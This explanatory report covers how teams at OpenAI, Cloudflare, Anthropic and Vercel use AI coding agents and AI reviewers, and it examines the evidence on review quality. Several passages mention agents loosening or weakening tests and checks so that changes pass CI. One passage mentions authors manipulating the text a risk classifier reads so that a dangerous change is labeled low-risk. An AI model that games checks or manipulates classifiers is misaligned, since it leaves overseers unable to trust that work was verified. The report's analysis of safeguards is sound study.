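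Codex cannot use a decision that exists only in a chat thread or an engineer's memory, so the team copies such decisions into the repository. For example, if the app stops responding because some code waits forever for a reply from another service, an engineer can use the Slack thread about the failure to ask Codex to add a timeout and update the reliability document to require one on every network call.

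Linters and CI jobs check that the documents are up to date, properly structured and linked to each other. An agent regularly looks for documents that no longer match the code and opens pull requests to correct them.

The map is still an advisory control. Stripe's harness inserts a rule when an agent reaches the matching files, but OpenAI's agents have to follow the pointers themselves. On long tasks, they may also lose the guidance they had at the start. In a June talk, *AI Native DevCon 2026 London* (Lopopolo, 2026), Lopopolo described work that runs through 15 context windows, by which time the harness has shortened the conversation repeatedly. When agents keep missing a rule, the team turns it into an automatic check.

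### Checks that return repair instructions

The app began as a single package of code and, as Lopopolo put it, "ended up with a mess". Nothing marked which functions were meant for use elsewhere, and agents had few clues about where one part of the business logic stopped and another began. The team split the code into hundreds of packages, a structure that would normally suit a far larger company.

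Each area of the product, such as app settings, now has six layers in a fixed order: Types, Config, Repo, Service, Runtime and UI. Types define the data, and UI is what appears on screen. Dependencies between layers may run in only one direction, which is usually read to mean that a screen may use a service but not the reverse. Functions that every area needs, such as login and telemetry, enter through one interface called Providers. With these limits, an agent can change how a screen looks without first checking whether any services rely on it.

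Custom linters and structural tests enforce the order. A structural test examines the source code itself instead of running the product. To check dependencies, it can read the lines in which each file names the other files it uses, identify the layers on both sides and compare the pair with a list of permitted ones. The team writes the error messages for the agent that will read them. An invented example might look like this:

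```
settings/service/save.ts uses settings/ui/theme.ts.
Service code must not depend on UI code.
Move the shared value to settings/types and use it from there.
See ARCHITECTURE.md for the permitted dependencies.
```

When the agent runs the check, it receives this message, moves the value and runs the check again. The instruction takes up no context until the agent makes the mistake, and it arrives even if the agent never opened ARCHITECTURE.md.

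Other checks require a timeout and a retry on each network call, or limit files to 350 lines so that an agent can read one without using much context. The team leaves many other choices open. For example, it requires Codex to validate data where it enters the app but doesn't specify how.

Codex also wrote these checks, and Lopopolo's article mentions nothing that would stop an agent from loosening one to get its change through. To prevent a similar problem, Anthropic's procedure for bug fixes blocks edits to the tests. OpenAI's team could get similar protection by making a person the code owner of the folder that holds the checks. That person would spend little time reviewing because most changes would not touch the folder.

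### A running app for every task

Checks on the source code cannot show whether a button works. At first, people tested the app by hand, but this became the bottleneck as the agents produced more code. The team therefore enabled Codex to start and operate the app.

Each task has its own git worktree, a separate working copy of the repository's files, and Codex can start a copy of the app from each worktree. Codex can use the Chrome DevTools Protocol, which lets programs control a browser, to click through the app, take screenshots and read the structure of each page.

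Each copy also comes with logs, metrics and traces. The app sends them to a program called Vector, which passes them to three databases that Codex can query. Codex can look up an error that never appears on screen, or find which step of a request took the longest. The databases disappear when the task ends. Latent Space quotes Lopopolo as saying the setup took about half an afternoon, because it mostly connects existing open-source tools.

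This makes prompts such as "ensure service startup completes in under 800ms" practical. The agent can start the app and read in the trace how long each step took, instead of having to guess from the code what was slow. The figures below are invented.

| Startup step | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Read the configuration | 90 ms | 90 ms |
| Open the local database | 210 ms | 210 ms |
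| Download document templates | 640 ms | Runs after startup |
| Start the remaining parts | 180 ms | 180 ms |
| Total | 1,120 ms | 480 ms |

The download takes more than half the startup time, so the agent moves it to after startup, restarts the app and measures again. Startup times vary, so the agent should repeat the measurement and look at the slowest results instead of relying on a single reading of 480 milliseconds. An engineer's computer may also be much faster than a user's.

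Startup time can also improve without any benefit to the user, because someone who opens the app to use a template still has to wait for it to download. Lopopolo's second example of a prompt, that no step in four important user journeys may take longer than two seconds, would help here. If opening a template is one of those journeys, the agent has to make the download faster or store the templates on the computer. The team would also need to add both limits to CI, or the next change could make startup slow again.

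These measurements all depend on quick builds. When a new version of Codex became less likely to wait for slow commands, the team changed its build system three times in a week until builds took less than a minute. If a build takes longer than that again, the engineers stop and split it into smaller parts.

### A bug from report to merge

By February 2026, Codex could take a bug from a single prompt to a merged fix. Suppose a user reports that the app forgets the chosen language after a restart. Following the steps that Lopopolo lists, the work might go like this:

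1. Codex checks the current state of the code, starts the app, selects French and restarts. The app comes back in English, and Codex records a video of it.
2. Codex finds that the settings page keeps the choice only in memory and adds code that saves it to disk.
3. Codex repeats the same clicks in the repaired app and records a second video, in which the app comes back in French.
4. Codex opens a pull request and answers comments from review agents and from any engineers who take an interest.
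5. Codex repairs any build failures and merges the change. It asks a person only if the work needs human judgment.

The fourth and fifth steps can involve a lot of waiting. A skill tells Codex to resolve conflicts with other people's changes, rerun flaky tests and monitor the pull request until it is merged into the main branch.

The two videos work much like a test that fails before a fix and passes after it, and a person can watch them in a minute or two. However, they show only the clicks that Codex chose, so they wouldn't reveal whether the new code had overwritten the user's other settings. They also don't stop the bug from coming back, so the team still needs a test.

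### When merging first makes sense

Engineers on the team may review a pull request before it is merged, but they do not have to. The repository is about as long as Bun's pull request, so reading all of it would have left such a small team little time for anything else. While a pull request waited for review, others changed the same files, and somebody had to reconcile the edits.

Agents now do most of the reviewing before a merge. At first the coding agent tried to satisfy every comment, and some changes went back and forth without being resolved. The team told the reviewing agents to favor merging and raise only the more important problems, and it let the coding agent postpone or reject comments. This keeps the work moving, but it also lets the coding agent dismiss a correct warning. OpenAI has not published how often its reviewing agents are right.

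The repository has few checks that can block a merge, and the team often handles flaky tests by rerunning them. Lopopolo justifies this by saying that "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive". For example, suppose each of the 1,500 pull requests took 15 minutes to review, for a total of 375 hours. If 75 of them had a fault that a reviewer would have caught, and each fault took an hour to fix later, merging without review would save the team 300 hours.

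A single serious fault could cancel that saving. The argument fails when a mistake does harm that no later change can undo, such as deleting data without a backup, publishing private information or sending money to the wrong account. It also fails if nobody notices the fault, or if other agents copy it before someone does. Lopopolo accepts that the approach would be irresponsible where agents produce few changes. But the number of changes affects only how much work waiting delays. A payments company could produce just as many changes and still be unable to recall a payment.

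OpenAI's team also had some protection between merging and release. The product is a desktop app, so merged code does not reach users until a person prepares a new version. A person must also approve a smoke test, a short check that the main features work, before the release. Engineers read a sample of the code after the merge, so the "0% human review" in the subtitle of Latent Space's interview applies only before the merge. A website that deploys after every merge would need some other protection.

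### From Friday cleanup to daily cleanup

Codex tends to copy the patterns it finds in a repository, including the bad ones. If one agent writes its own version of a function that already exists, later agents may copy that version, and anyone fixing a bug will then have to fix it in every copy.

For a while, the team's seven engineers spent every Friday, 20% of their week, cleaning up what they called "AI slop". Lopopolo says this did not scale. In his London talk, he describes the Fridays more favorably, as days when engineers collected the problems that had made pull requests hard to merge that week and looked for ways to prevent each kind from recurring. The manual cleanup probably helped the team learn which rules it needed to automate.

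The team wrote those rules down as "golden principles". For example, agents should use shared functions instead of writing their own, and they should validate data instead of guessing its structure. Agents now regularly search the code for violations, update the quality scores and open small pull requests with fixes. Tessl's *OpenAI's Framework for Shipping Code at 70 PRs/Week* (2026) adds that a person gives each proposal a thumbs up or down, which the next run takes into account.

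Lopopolo says most of the repairs take less than a minute to review and then merge automatically. Frequent small repairs stop a bad pattern from spreading for weeks. But a minute leaves little time to judge whether a repair has changed what the product does, so the team relies on its tests for that. It also relies on agents to grade code that agents wrote, and it has not published the grades or any other measure of whether the code has improved.

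The cleanup replaces engineers' time with computing. Lopopolo estimates that a third of the tokens go to planning, tickets and documentation, a third to writing code and the rest to work that runs in CI. He recommends using a billion tokens a day, which Latent Space estimates would cost roughly $2,000 to $3,000.

### Does the product do what it should?

Birgitta Böckeler, an engineer at the consultancy Thoughtworks, responded to OpenAI's article in *Harness Engineering*, a memo written six days later (Böckeler, 2026). She welcomed the article's detail but saw the lack of "verification of functionality and behaviour" as a large gap, because the measures described all aim to make code easy to maintain. She also noted that OpenAI has an interest in people believing that AI can maintain software.

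Her objection is slightly too broad, because an agent that operates the app and records the result is checking behavior. But OpenAI reports no defect rate, no count of fixes that failed and no comparison with code written by people. The app's hundreds of users are some evidence that it is useful, but not of how many faults it has. Lopopolo later gave the criticism some support. He said that when the team first released the app, agents were weak at testing the finished version because they had no documents or tools for downloading it, starting it and trying the main features.

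In a longer article, *Harness engineering for coding agent users* (2026), Böckeler extends the argument to other teams that give agents a lot of freedom. Along with some manual testing, many of them rely on agent-written tests, which she considers "not good enough yet". Linters reliably find duplicated code and forbidden dependencies, but neither they nor review agents reliably notice that an agent has misunderstood the request or added an unnecessary feature.

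Lopopolo said in June that every component of the interface needs snapshot tests that together run every branch of its code. A snapshot test stores the component's current output and fails if that output later changes. If a price is wrong when the agent creates the snapshot, the test stores the wrong price and passes, then fails when someone corrects the price.

OpenAI's Lopopolo warns that other teams should not expect the same results without a similar investment in their repositories, and that nobody yet knows whether code written entirely by agents will stay coherent over several years. The team also had the advantage of starting without existing code. Böckeler expects older software to be harder, because a team that adds strict checks to code that has never had them may get more warnings than it can handle. In April, Lopopolo told Latent Space that models still needed a lot of guidance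 to turn a new product idea into a working prototype and to do the hardest reorganizations of existing code.

### Faster merging and less steering

By the spring of 2026, the engineers had found that most people could manage only three to five Codex sessions at once before they began to lose track of them. *Una especificación de código abierto para la orquestación de Codex* (Kotliarskyi, Zhu and Brock, 2026) describes Symphony, the system the team built to solve this problem. Symphony watches a task board, starts an agent for each open task and restarts any agent that crashes or gets stuck. Engineers review the results instead of following each session. On some teams at OpenAI, merged pull requests rose sixfold in the first three weeks.

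Early versions of Symphony resembled Stripe's blueprints, with Codex editing the code while ordinary software pushed the branch and ran the tests. The team found this too restrictive. It now gives Codex a goal and tools and lets it decide on the steps, including whether to open several pull requests. Neither company has published measurements showing which arrangement leads to fewer faults.

Tessl reports a larger increase on Lopopolo's team, from 3.5 pull requests per engineer per week with GPT-5.2 to 70 with GPT-5.5. The first figure conflicts with OpenAI's earlier account of 1,500 pull requests in five months, because at 3.5 a week even seven engineers would have merged only about 540. The original rate was 3.5 a day, or 17.5 in a five-day week, so if 70 is correct, the increase was fourfold, not twentyfold. Neither this increase nor Symphony's sixfold rise measures the size or quality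 of the changes.

Symphony's users also lost the ability to correct an agent partway through a task, and some results missed the goal completely. The team responded by improving its documents and tests, and engineers still work directly with Codex on ambiguous problems. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents in the company's research organization became more successful between January and July, but people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Those researchers do different work from Lopopolo's team, but the figures suggest that guidance can matter in long tasks, and a system that shows people only the result is a poor fit for tasks that need it.

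## How Cloudflare uses AI reviewers before merging

Cloudflare, whose network speeds up and protects websites, relies on AI reviewers before a merge, as OpenAI's team does. The reviewers can approve or block a pull request. Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) explains how they work and reports a month of results.

Engineers at Cloudflare often waited hours for a first review. In an early attempt to speed this up, the company gave a model the changed lines and asked it to find bugs. The model made vague suggestions, reported syntax errors that did not exist, and advised adding error handling to functions that already had it.

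### From pull request to verdict

The current system runs in CI. It first drops files that reviewers don't need, such as lists of exact dependency versions and most generated code. It keeps database migrations, which change a database's structure, even if a tool generated them. Ordinary code then chooses the reviewers based on the change's size and file names.

| Tier | Change | Agents | Average cost |
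|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | Up to 10 lines in up to 20 files | A coordinator and one general reviewer | $0.20 |
| Lite | Up to 100 lines in up to 20 files | A coordinator and three reviewers | $0.67 |
| Full | Anything larger, or any security-sensitive file | A coordinator and up to seven specialists | $1.68 |

The specialists cover security, performance, code quality, documentation, releases, Cloudflare's internal engineering rules and the upkeep of the AGENTS.md instruction file.

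The system recognizes security-sensitive files by their paths, for example if they are in a folder called "auth", so it could miss some dangerous changes. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) describes a one-line change that looked routine but would have broken authentication for a production service. At Cloudflare, a change like that would get the smallest review unless its path marked it as security-sensitive.

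Each specialist reads a shared file of pull request details, then opens the changes relevant to its subject. It can also search the rest of the repository. Its prompt lists what to report and what to ignore. The security reviewer, for example, must ignore theoretical risks that depend on unlikely conditions. Cloudflare says these lists do much to prevent noise, but a reviewer may also leave out a real fault if it wrongly treats the conditions as unlikely.

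The specialists label each finding as critical, a warning or a suggestion. The coordinator, which usually runs on a stronger model, then removes duplicates, reconsiders the severity of each finding and drops any that seem speculative or wrong. If it is unsure, it can read the source code itself. It posts one comment and follows set rules:

| Remaining findings | Action |
|---|---|
| None, or only suggestions | Approve |
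| Some warnings, but no risk to production | Approve with comments |
| Several warnings that suggest a pattern of risk | Withdraw any earlier approval by the system |
| Any critical finding or risk to production | Block the merge |

A human reviewer can force an approval by commenting "break glass", for instance to release an urgent fix. Engineers can also dispute individual findings by replying "won't fix", which the system treats as resolving the finding, or "I disagree", which makes the coordinator evaluate their reason and possibly respond with a counterargument. Cloudflare describes the system as a first pass, not a replacement for human review.

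### A month of reviews

Between March 10 and April 9, 2026, the system completed 131,246 reviews of 48,095 pull requests. There were more reviews than pull requests because the system reviews a change again when the engineer pushes fixes. The median review took 3 minutes and 39 seconds. Reviews cost $1.19 on average, for a total of about $156,000, or $3.25 per pull request.

Cloudflare reports 159,103 findings, or about 1.2 per review, although its breakdown by reviewer adds up to 145,207. The system repeats an unfixed finding in each new review, so the total may count some problems more than once.

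Cloudflare says the system flags real bugs with "impressive accuracy" but gives no rate of false alarms or missed bugs. The closest figure it gives is that engineers overrode the system 288 times, on 0.6% of pull requests. This is weak evidence of accuracy, because engineers can also dismiss a finding by replying to it, and a single warning does not block a merge. Cloudflare acknowledges that its AI reviewers struggle to judge a system's overall design, effects on other systems and bugs that depend on exact timing.

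### Anthropic's rise from 16% to 54%

Anthropic's Code Review, announced in March 2026, also runs several agents in parallel. They look for bugs, try to verify them and rank them by severity. The reviews take longer than Cloudflare's and cost at least 12 times as much.

| | Cloudflare | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Time per review | 3 min 39 s (median) | About 20 minutes (average) |
| Average cost | $1.19 | $15–25 |
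| Average findings | 1.2 per review | 0.5 on changes under 50 lines, 7.5 on changes over 1,000 |
| Disagreement by engineers | Overrides on 0.6% of pull requests | Less than 1% of findings marked incorrect |
| Approves changes | Yes | No |

After Anthropic introduced the tool internally, the share of its pull requests that received substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54%. The company does not define "substantive", and the second figure probably includes the tool's own comments. The increase therefore shows that more changes get a detailed response, but it does not measure how many more faults engineers fix before merging.

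Clinton's *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle* gives a more informative estimate, that Anthropic's current automated checks would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, its chat service. These bugs are a hard sample because they had already escaped the checks in use at the time.

### Why accepted findings say little about missed faults

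A reviewer's precision is the share of its findings that are real faults, and its recall is the share of real faults that it finds. Suppose a team opens 100 pull requests, 10 of which contain one fault each, and tries two reviewers that each make at most one finding per pull request.

| | Cautious reviewer | Thorough reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Findings | 2 | 12 |
| Real faults among them | 2 | 8 |
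| Precision | 2 / 2 = 100% | 8 / 12 = 67% |
| Recall | 2 / 10 = 20% | 8 / 10 = 80% |
| Faults missed | 8 | 2 |

Engineers would reject none of the cautious reviewer's findings and a third of the thorough one's. The cautious reviewer looks better by that measure, even though it misses four times as many faults. Engineers can reject only the findings they receive, so Anthropic's figure of less than 1% measures only precision. It may also make precision look higher than it is, because it omits wrong comments that engineers ignore without marking.

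*CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's commercial reviewer, Gemini Code Assist, on 174 pull requests with known faults. The reviewer's comments were useful 78% of the time, but it found only 8.1% of the faults.

AI reviewers can also reject correct work. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) cites a test in which 12 current models reviewed hardware designs. All but one missed at most 3.5% of the faulty designs, but the models rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct ones.

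### Testing reviewers on known bugs

*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) presents CRBugBench, the best independent test of AI reviewers in 2026. It contains 1,000 bugs from the histories of 98 open-source projects. Human reviewers caught half of the bugs before the merge. People found the other half only afterwards, and the researchers traced each of those to the pull request that introduced it. An agent receives the pull request and the repository as it was at the time, without being told that there is a bug, and writes a ranked list of findings. Three models then vote on whether any finding matches the bug.

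The best agent, Claude Opus 5 running in GitHub's Copilot, had the bug among its first five findings in 71.9% of cases, at an average cost of $2.97. Claude Opus 4.6, released about five months earlier, did so in 47.7%. Opus 5 found 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught. It also found 64.2% of those they had missed, which is strong evidence that AI review is worth adding.

The test cannot show whether agents are better reviewers than people, because the researchers chose equal numbers of bugs that human reviewers had caught and missed, which fixed the human score at exactly 50%. Together, people and the best agent would have found 82.1% of the bugs, about ten percentage points more than the agent alone.

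Detection was up to 25.5% lower on another 800 bugs from two private repositories at a large company. Only 23% of those bugs were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46% in the open-source projects. The private results are probably a better guide for a company like Cloudflare, whose AI reviewers also check internal code.

Agents opened the relevant file in 95.6% of runs but correctly identified the bug in only 56.2%, so they rarely failed because they had overlooked the file. They spent most of their steps reading and searching, and ran code in only 8% of them. A reviewer that runs code more often to check suspected bugs might do better.

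CRBugBench measures recall but not precision, because every pull request in it contains a bug. Most of the researchers work at Microsoft, which owns Copilot. Stronger models have come out since they ran the test.

### Monperrus's case against mandatory human review

In *The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026), Martin Monperrus argues that agents should replace people as the normal reviewers of code. The argument has three parts:

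- Agents can serve every purpose of review at lower cost. These purposes are finding defects, enforcing style, spreading knowledge and keeping the team aware of changes.
- Requiring people to review agents' code creates a bottleneck and gives false assurance, because tired reviewers approve anything that looks right and passes the tests.
- As agents improve, they leave fewer faults for people to catch, while human review costs as much as before. Developers at large organizations spend 10% to 15% of their working hours on it.

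Monperrus would still require a person to approve high-risk changes, new architecture, and regulated code that a named person must be accountable for. Vercel has tried a similar approach, merging low-risk changes without human review.

The essay draws on earlier research and contains no new experiments. Much of its evidence is about how well agents write patches that pass tests, which is a different skill from finding faults in a patch. CRBugBench gives the third part some support, since the best score rose by 24 percentage points in five months. But the best agent still missed about one in five of the bugs that human reviewers had caught. Human reviewers were also better at spotting code that would be hard to maintain, and they may know about plans that aren't in the repository.

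A survey by LeadDev, a publisher and events company for engineering leaders, suggests that Monperrus is right to worry about false assurance. *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders say...* (Kerner, 2026) reports the answers of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the US and Europe. CodeRabbit, which sponsored the survey, sells AI code review, so it benefits if companies believe human review cannot keep up.

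In the survey, 82% said developers manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging it. But 58% said they understand the intent of this code but not every detail, and another 11% mostly check that it runs and passes its tests.

Forty-seven percent of respondents said their organizations rely on coding agents to review code that those agents wrote. The published figure does not separate out organizations that also require human review. At 74% of respondents' organizations, a person always or usually verifies what the AI reviewer flags, but this catches only false alarms. Tracking defects that reach production would help identify what the reviewer missed, but just 22% do this.

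### When the writer and the reviewer make the same mistake

Monperrus concedes that a reviewer from the same model family as the coding agent may miss the same faults. In the library's reservation feature, the agent assumed that a returned book was ready to collect. A second copy of the model might read the request the same way and find nothing wrong with the code.

*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that using copies of one model makes such errors worse, but acknowledges that none of the studies it cites directly tested a model reviewing similar models' code without an outside reference. A later experiment, *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), came closer to such a test. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each wrote solutions to 116 programming problems, then each reviewed and corrected both sets without running the code. The table gives the share of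 final programs that passed hidden tests.

| Writer | No review | Claude reviews | GPT reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

Claude gained nothing from reviewing its own work, as the theory of shared blind spots predicts. But GPT's reviews improved its own programs by 12.9 percentage points and made Claude's worse, breaking 13 correct programs and repairing only three. The reviewer's ability therefore seems to matter at least as much as whether it is a different model from the one that wrote the code.

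*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) found some benefit from mixing models. The test used 150 errors planted in code and text that Claude had written. Two separate reviews by Claude found 42.7% of them, while one by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. However, two reviews by GPT-5.4 did nearly as well as the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer. The planted errors may also differ from Claude's own mistakes.

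In CRBugBench, combining three reviews from different models worked no better than combining three from the same model. In one pull request for Selenium, a tool that controls web browsers, every model accepted a faulty condition because the description and a code comment both said it worked as intended.

Different models also make the same errors in security review. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 265 changes that had introduced real vulnerabilities. The best model found 78.1%, but all eight missed the same 23. If their errors had been independent, the expected number missed by all eight would probably have been below one. Those 23 may be very hard to find, or the grading may have been too strict, but in either case using more of these models together would not have helped find them.

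Monperrus proposes that several agents, perhaps using different models, should have to agree before a merge. This helps only with faults that at least one agent can detect. Clinton writes that Anthropic's specialized review agents "do not share biases and blindspots", which is too strong a claim if they run on the same model. Separate prompts can direct agents to different problems, but the agents can still share the model's misunderstandings.

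Information from outside the model is more likely to expose a shared misunderstanding. It could be a requirement a person wrote, the result of running the code, or the opinion of someone who works at the library desk.

A team can estimate what share of bugs its AI reviewer catches by tracing past production bugs to the pull requests that introduced them and running the reviewer on those changes. Anthropic's security team also tries to slip malicious changes past new AI reviewers, and a person must approve the reviewers' comments until the reviewers have earned trust. Once automated approvals begin, people check a sample of them, with more attention to riskier changes. This can reveal faults that no reviewer flagged, if the people checking read the code closely.

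## Vercel's trial of merging low-risk changes without human review

Cloudflare treats AI review as a first pass, but Vercel, which hosts websites and apps, lets changes that appear low-risk merge with only an agent's approval. Phamous, Taylor and Dodds (2026), in *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review*, describe how the company tested this in a repository that holds its marketing site, documentation, sign-up pages, dashboards and internal tools. The repository receives more than 400 pull requests a week.

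Before the trial, a person had to approve every pull request. The average wait from readiness to merge was 29 hours. Reviewers approved more than half of the pull requests without comment and 18% in under five minutes.

### Agreeing on a change and checking that it works

Phamous and colleagues distinguish two purposes of review: agreeing on what to build and how (alignment), and confirming that the result works (verification). They argue that most changes to a mature product need only verification, and that AI does this well.

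The library's reservation feature needed alignment because the agent and its tests both treated a returned book as ready to collect. Changing the color of the library's search button requires little agreement, and someone only has to check that the button is still readable.

However, Vercel's system sorts changes by risk and does little to verify them. The sorting model cannot run code or open other files, and Phamous and colleagues describe no separate search for bugs in low-risk changes. That leaves CI and the author to catch bugs in those changes. Vercel's *Agent responsibly* tells engineers that putting their name on a pull request means they have read and understood it, and warns that relying on review alone, by people or by AI, is a losing battle. If the author of a low-risk change merges an agent's code without reading it, no person has read it, and the trial did not measure how often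 that happened.

*Beyond Code Generation* (2026) argues that teams should match review to the risk of each change. A high-risk change may need independent tests, security checks and a review by the code's owner, while a documentation edit may need far less.

### How the classifier sorts changes

The classifier is a call to Google's Gemini model. It receives the changed lines, the title and the description, and returns one of two risk levels.

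| Risk level | Typical changes | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| High | Authentication, payments, data integrity, security, infrastructure | A person must approve |
| Low | Appearance, tests, documentation, refactoring, features that are switched off | The agent approves, and the author may still ask for a review |

The model quotes lines from the change, then gives its reasons and a summary, and states the risk level last. Because a model writes its answer in order, the quotes and reasons can influence the risk level it gives. This makes the model less likely to rely on a harmless-sounding title, although it can still quote the wrong lines.

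Two fixed rules override the model. A change to 100 or more files is always labeled high risk, and changes to files with a code owner always need a person's approval. Engineers can click "Incorrect?" to dispute a label, and Vercel adds confirmed mistakes to the classifier's evals. Each assessment costs about 5.4 cents.

Vercel's low-risk category includes tests, which is questionable because an agent can get faulty code through CI by weakening a test. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes a more careful system, RADAR, which approves low-risk changes automatically. RADAR treats added tests as safe, but it excludes automated jobs with "test" in their names so that people still oversee changes to the testing infrastructure.

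### Three phases and the conditions for stopping

Vercel introduced the system in three phases:

1. The classifier labeled every pull request, but nothing else changed. Engineers compared the labels with their own judgment and spent about three weeks improving the prompt.
2. The agent posted each label and its reasons as a comment, so that engineers could dispute them.
3. The agent began approving low-risk changes, which satisfied branch protection without a person.

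Vercel decided beforehand to end the experiment if the revert rate passed 5.1% (three times its usual 1.7%), if rollbacks passed 7.2 a week (also meant to be three times the usual number), or if the team's mood turned negative. Setting limits in advance makes it harder for an enthusiastic team to explain away a bad result.

These limits were loose, though. At 400 changes a week, the usual revert rate means about seven reverts, and the limit allowed about 20. If 230 of those changes skipped review, roughly 6% of them could have needed reverting before the overall rate reached the limit. Vercel also set a stricter limit of 1% on reverts among the changes that skipped review, which is a much better test of the policy. Vercel does not explain how it would have measured the team's mood.

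### Faster merges and one incident

During the trial, 671 low-risk changes skipped review, and Vercel reverted none of them. Another 513 low-risk changes were reviewed even though they didn't have to be, and Vercel reverted two of them. Merging became much faster.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to merge | 29 hours | 10.9 hours |
| Pull requests per author per week | 2.6 | 3.8 |
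| Pull requests per reviewer per week | 13 | Just over 5 |
| Time to first review of large, high-risk changes | 24.7 hours | 9.0 hours |
| Rollbacks per week | 2.8 | 1.9 |

A minority of changes that waited for days probably accounted for much of the original 29-hour average merge time, since the median was 2.3 hours for reviewed changes and half an hour for those that skipped review. Coding agents were improving in this period, so the policy may not explain all of the increase in pull requests per author. More merges now happen in the evening and at weekends, when fewer colleagues may be around to notice a fault.

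Some of the figures don't fit together. A rollback limit of 7.2 implies a baseline of 2.4 a week, not 2.8. According to the title, 58% of all pull requests merge without human review, but 671 of the 1,184 low-risk ones is 57%. The share of all pull requests must have been lower in that sample, so the 58% may come from a different period.

One rollback followed an incident caused by an engineer's change to how the site redirects visitors. The classifier had marked the change as high risk, and a person reviewed, approved and merged it. The classifier recognized a risky kind of change but did not find the fault, so the reviewer still had to work out which redirect would fail. Phamous and colleagues therefore give the classifier too much credit when they conclude that it caught the dangerous change and the human let it through.

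Vercel hoped that a lighter workload would improve the remaining reviews. The share of high-risk reviews that raised a security concern rose from 6.3% to 27.2%, although the classifier's warning may have prompted some of those comments. Reviewers still rubber-stamped 11.9% of high-risk changes, down from 12.4%.

### What zero reverts in 671 changes can show

A sample with no reverts doesn't mean that the underlying rate is zero. If each change had a probability *p* of a revert, the chance of seeing none in 671 would be (1 − *p*)<sup>671</sup>. At *p* = 0.55%, that chance is 2.5%, so a standard 95% interval runs from zero to 0.55%. Vercel used a slightly different method, the Wilson interval, whose upper end for a sample with no reverts is:

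3.84 / (671 + 3.84) = 0.57%

Both round to 0.6%, or about six reverts per 1,000 changes.

The reviewed group's rate was 2 / 513 = 0.39%, with a Wilson interval from about 0.1% to 1.4%. The two intervals overlap. A direct comparison gives the same answer. Suppose review made no difference and the two reverts fell at random among all 1,184 changes. The chance that both would land in the reviewed group is:

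(513 / 1,184) × (512 / 1,183) = 19%

A result like Vercel's would therefore occur by chance about one time in five. It is no evidence that review causes reverts and only weak evidence that skipping review is harmless. If skipping review doubled the revert rate from 0.2% to 0.4%, Vercel would need about 12,000 changes in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That would take more than a year, even if every change in the repository were low-risk.

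### Why the two groups are hard to compare

Engineers chose which low-risk changes to have reviewed. They may have chosen the ones that worried them, which would make the reviewed group riskier from the start and the unreviewed group look better than it should. Some teams also asked for review out of habit or to share knowledge, and 70% of the voluntary reviews contained no comments. Reviewers may have caught faults that would otherwise have led to reverts. Separating these effects would require assigning changes to review at random.

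Counting reverts also leaves out many mistakes. Engineers often fix small mistakes, especially in documentation, with a new change instead of a revert. Mistakes in the code for a switched-off feature can't affect users until someone turns the feature on, perhaps weeks later. Vercel does not report how long it watched each change after the merge.

Reviewers asked for corrections on 0.9% of low-risk changes, which gives a rough idea of how common problems were that did not lead to a revert. If that is a share of the reviewed changes, a similar rate among the 671 unreviewed ones would mean that a reviewer would have sent back about six of them. If it is a share of all low-risk changes, the figure is about 14. Some of the requests may have been matters of taste, and the reviewed changes may have been harder. But even six would be more than the total number of reverts in both groups.

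Someone could carefully read a random sample of the merged changes that skipped review, which would take less work than a year-long experiment. This would count faults directly, and faults are probably far more common than reverts.

### The security changes that the classifier missed

The classifier labels 93% of data-integrity changes and 92% of security changes as high risk. It labels the other 7% and 8% as low risk, and those changes can merge without review unless one of the fixed rules applies. If the repository had 25 security changes a month, about two would be labeled low risk.

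How much the missed security changes matter depends on what they are. One might only reword an error message on the sign-in page, while another might be dangerous in a way that is hard to see, in which case a second reader would be useful. Phamous and colleagues don't describe the missed changes or give the number of changes behind the percentages.

Vercel has told the classifier to prefer false alarms, because a needless review does little harm and a missed danger may reach users. It has also told the classifier to label a change low-risk if it finds no evidence of risk in the code. These instructions conflict when the danger lies outside the changed lines. Suppose an engineer tidies up a rounding function that a billing page elsewhere uses to calculate invoices. Nothing in the changed code refers to payments, so the classifier would probably label it low-risk. CRBugBench's private repositories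 showed that this situation is common.

Unlike Vercel's system, Meta's sends a change to a person by default. Its AI reviewer approves a change only if it can place every part in a known safe category, such as the removal of unused code, with a confidence of at least 8 out of 10.

Vercel could be more cautious without adding many reviews. The classifier marks only 0.2% of styling changes and 0.4% of documentation changes as high risk. Even wrongly flagging 5% of all 400 weekly changes would add only 20 reviews a week.

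The author of a change writes the text that the classifier reads, so they could try to manipulate the result. Vercel cleans the text first, gives the model no tools, accepts only the two labels as an answer and never automatically approves changes from unfamiliar authors. It acknowledges that no single defense is absolute, but says the worst outcome of an attack is that one low-risk pull request is approved automatically. This understates the problem, because an attacker would try to get a dangerous change labeled low-risk.

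### Does routine review catch anything?

Phamous and colleagues conclude that "mandatory review was already theater", because 52% of Vercel's reviews produced nothing. That figure is not unusual. Voss cites research presented in 2024 on five large projects, where reviewers approved 64.7% of pull requests without a comment. Salesforce's *Scaling code reviews* attributes such approvals to a failure of the system, in which reviewers skim changes when a thorough review seems not worth the effort.

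Intercom's *AI is approving our pull requests* adds that people had reviewed and approved every product change that caused an outage in the past. This shows that human review is fallible, but little more. If every change needs a person's approval, every faulty change that gets through will have it. Judging the value of review would also require counting the faults it stopped.

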